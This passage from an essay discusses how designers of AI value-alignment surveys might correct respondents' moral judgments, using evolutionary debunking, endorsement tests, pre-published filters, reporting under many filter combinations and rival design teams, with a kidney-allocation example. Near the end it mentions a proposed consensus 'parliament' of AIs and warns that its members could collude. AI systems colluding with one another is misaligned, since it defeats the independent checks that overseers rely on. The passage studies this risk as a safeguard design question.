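A more far-reaching kind of correction rejects moral judgments because of what caused them. Singer argues this way about pushing people to their deaths, since he thinks evolution explains our horror without justifying it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what such arguments imply for AI. In their example, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to cause it. The belief could still be true, but the person would no longer be justified in holding it. A moral belief may likewise be unjustified if natural selection produced it without regard to moral truth.

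These arguments could rule out many moral judgments. Dale and Saad cite philosophers who use them against retribution and against favouring humans over other animals. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use one against egoism, but argue that it does not undermine universal benevolence. Applying such arguments to the kidney survey might remove the penalty for past crimes and any special concern for patients with children. The remaining judgments would look a lot like utilitarianism, which Singer defends.

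Dale and Saad add that debunking could affect whose preferences count. Designers might exclude people whose preferences come from debunked beliefs about in-groups and out-groups. But debunking can also lead designers to include more people or views, because reducing confidence in our current moral beliefs can give us reason to consider views we had dismissed.

Even when a debunking argument succeeds, deleting the debunked answers is usually a mistake. Suppose an evolved bias leads 95% of people to answer "A" if A is right and 85% to answer "A" if it is wrong. An "A" answer is very weak evidence for A (0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12). But a "not A" answer is three times as likely if A is wrong as if it is right (0.15/0.05), because few people give it unless they have a reason to resist the bias. Designers should therefore check whether the share of "not A" answers is closer to 5% or 15%. If they delete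 every "A" answer as a product of evolution, they learn nothing, because the remaining answers are all "not A" whether or not A is right.

Nobody knows these percentages for a disputed moral question. Evolution presumably also influenced our belief that suffering is bad, which few debunkers want to give up. So which beliefs someone chooses to debunk can depend heavily on the moral theory they already find plausible.

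Dale and Saad think it is safer for powerful AI systems to change their values too little in response to these arguments than too much, because responding wrongly could make a safe system dangerous, and even a correct response wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. Similar caution makes sense when preparing training data. Researchers who mark a suspect verdict can still remove it later, but they can't easily recover one they deleted without a record. This caution does mean that some real prejudices will stay in the data for longer.

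### Asking respondents to accept the correction

The endorsement test would block many debunking filters. Someone who thinks parents have a special claim to a kidney probably won't change their mind on learning that natural selection made people care about children. But Dale and Saad point out that some people may want to take evidence about the origins of their values into account, or to defer to experts who do. Designers could then correct only those people's judgments.

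Designers shouldn't rely on approval after the fact, as the respondent who read about ex-offenders shows, because people can also be grateful to someone who manipulated them. As with new facts, designers should ask people to agree to a correction rule before applying it, then show each person the corrected verdict and let them object. If most people accept a rule against "bias" but object to what it does to their own answers, they probably meant something different by the word than the designers did.

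The test lets open prejudice through, and it also leaves out affected people who never took the survey. Conitzer and colleagues note that small children and animals can't easily express preferences and might need representatives. Ex-offenders can speak for themselves, but if none took the survey, the respondents' approval can't make a correction fair to them.

### Fixing the filters in advance

Designers could publish their filters before seeing any answers, so that they can't try several and keep the one whose result they like. Suppose opinion is evenly divided, and each of 20 possible filters has an independent 5% chance of producing a statistically significant majority. The chance that at least one does is 64%. Real filters overlap, so the chance would be lower, but it could still be much higher than the 5% that readers would assume.

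A filter can be unfair even if it is published in advance. Designers could announce that they will drop every answer that penalises drinkers. They may also know from earlier surveys which views are popular, and so be able to predict how a filter will change the result. Sometimes they will discover a real problem only after seeing the data, such as a filter that treats two statements as contradictory when careful people accept both. They should then be free to change the filter, as long as they explain why and also report the original result.

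### Reporting results under many filters

Another safeguard is to publish the results under every reasonable combination of filters. Suppose designers ask people whether a past violent crime should lower a patient's priority. They consider four filters: an attention check, a consistency test, a test of factual knowledge, and one that removes answers they attribute to hostility towards ex-offenders. Using or omitting each filter gives 16 combinations. A majority might say yes in all eight combinations without the hostility filter, and no in all eight with it.

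Of the four filters, only the one with the most moral content changes which side wins. Reporting that half of the analyses found a majority for one side and half for the other would be accurate but unhelpful, because it would leave this out. Designers should therefore show the result with and without each filter.

Readers also shouldn't count the analyses as votes. If the designers added two more versions of the hostility filter and used at most one version at a time, there would be 32 combinations, and 24 would include one of them. Three quarters of the analyses would then show a majority for no, although the answers hadn't changed. Reporting the results of many filters doesn't expose a mistake that all the analyses share. If the survey never let people say that a crime should count only when it was recent, no combination of filters would reveal that view.

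### Giving the data to designers who disagree

Designers with rival moral theories could each correct the same raw answers without seeing each other's results. Suppose a utilitarian team, a team that emphasises rights and a team that believes in retribution report that 71%, 74% and 72% of people, respectively, would give patients higher priority for waiting longer, but that 22%, 35% and 61% would give them lower priority for past crimes. The designers' theories heavily influenced the result for crime but barely affected the one for waiting time.

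Agreement between the teams isn't always evidence of what the public thinks, because rival theories sometimes reject the same view. The reversed copy of the data can also help show where the agreement comes from. If support for counting waiting time falls to roughly 30% in all three teams' results, the agreement comes from the public's answers. If support stays above 70%, the agreement comes from the teams' corrections.

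Dale and Saad propose something similar for AI systems that are already running. They would give power to a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks, for example a utilitarian, a defender of duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The parliament would act only if most or all of its members agreed. Dale and Saad hope that the members will fall for different bad arguments. They warn that letting members debate could lead to groupthink or collusion, which is also a good reason to keep the teams of designers apart.

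This safeguard depends on who counts as a rival. Three teams of philosophers could disagree about utilitarianism and still all overlook something a dialysis patient could have told them. The safeguard also doesn't settle what to do when the teams disagree. Dale and Saad concede that their parliament is less appealing where waiting is dangerous, as in highway driving. A donated kidney doesn't stay usable for long, so a hospital would need a fallback rule for disputed cases, such as choosing the patient who has waited longest. It should publish that rule as its own decision rather than attribute it to the public.
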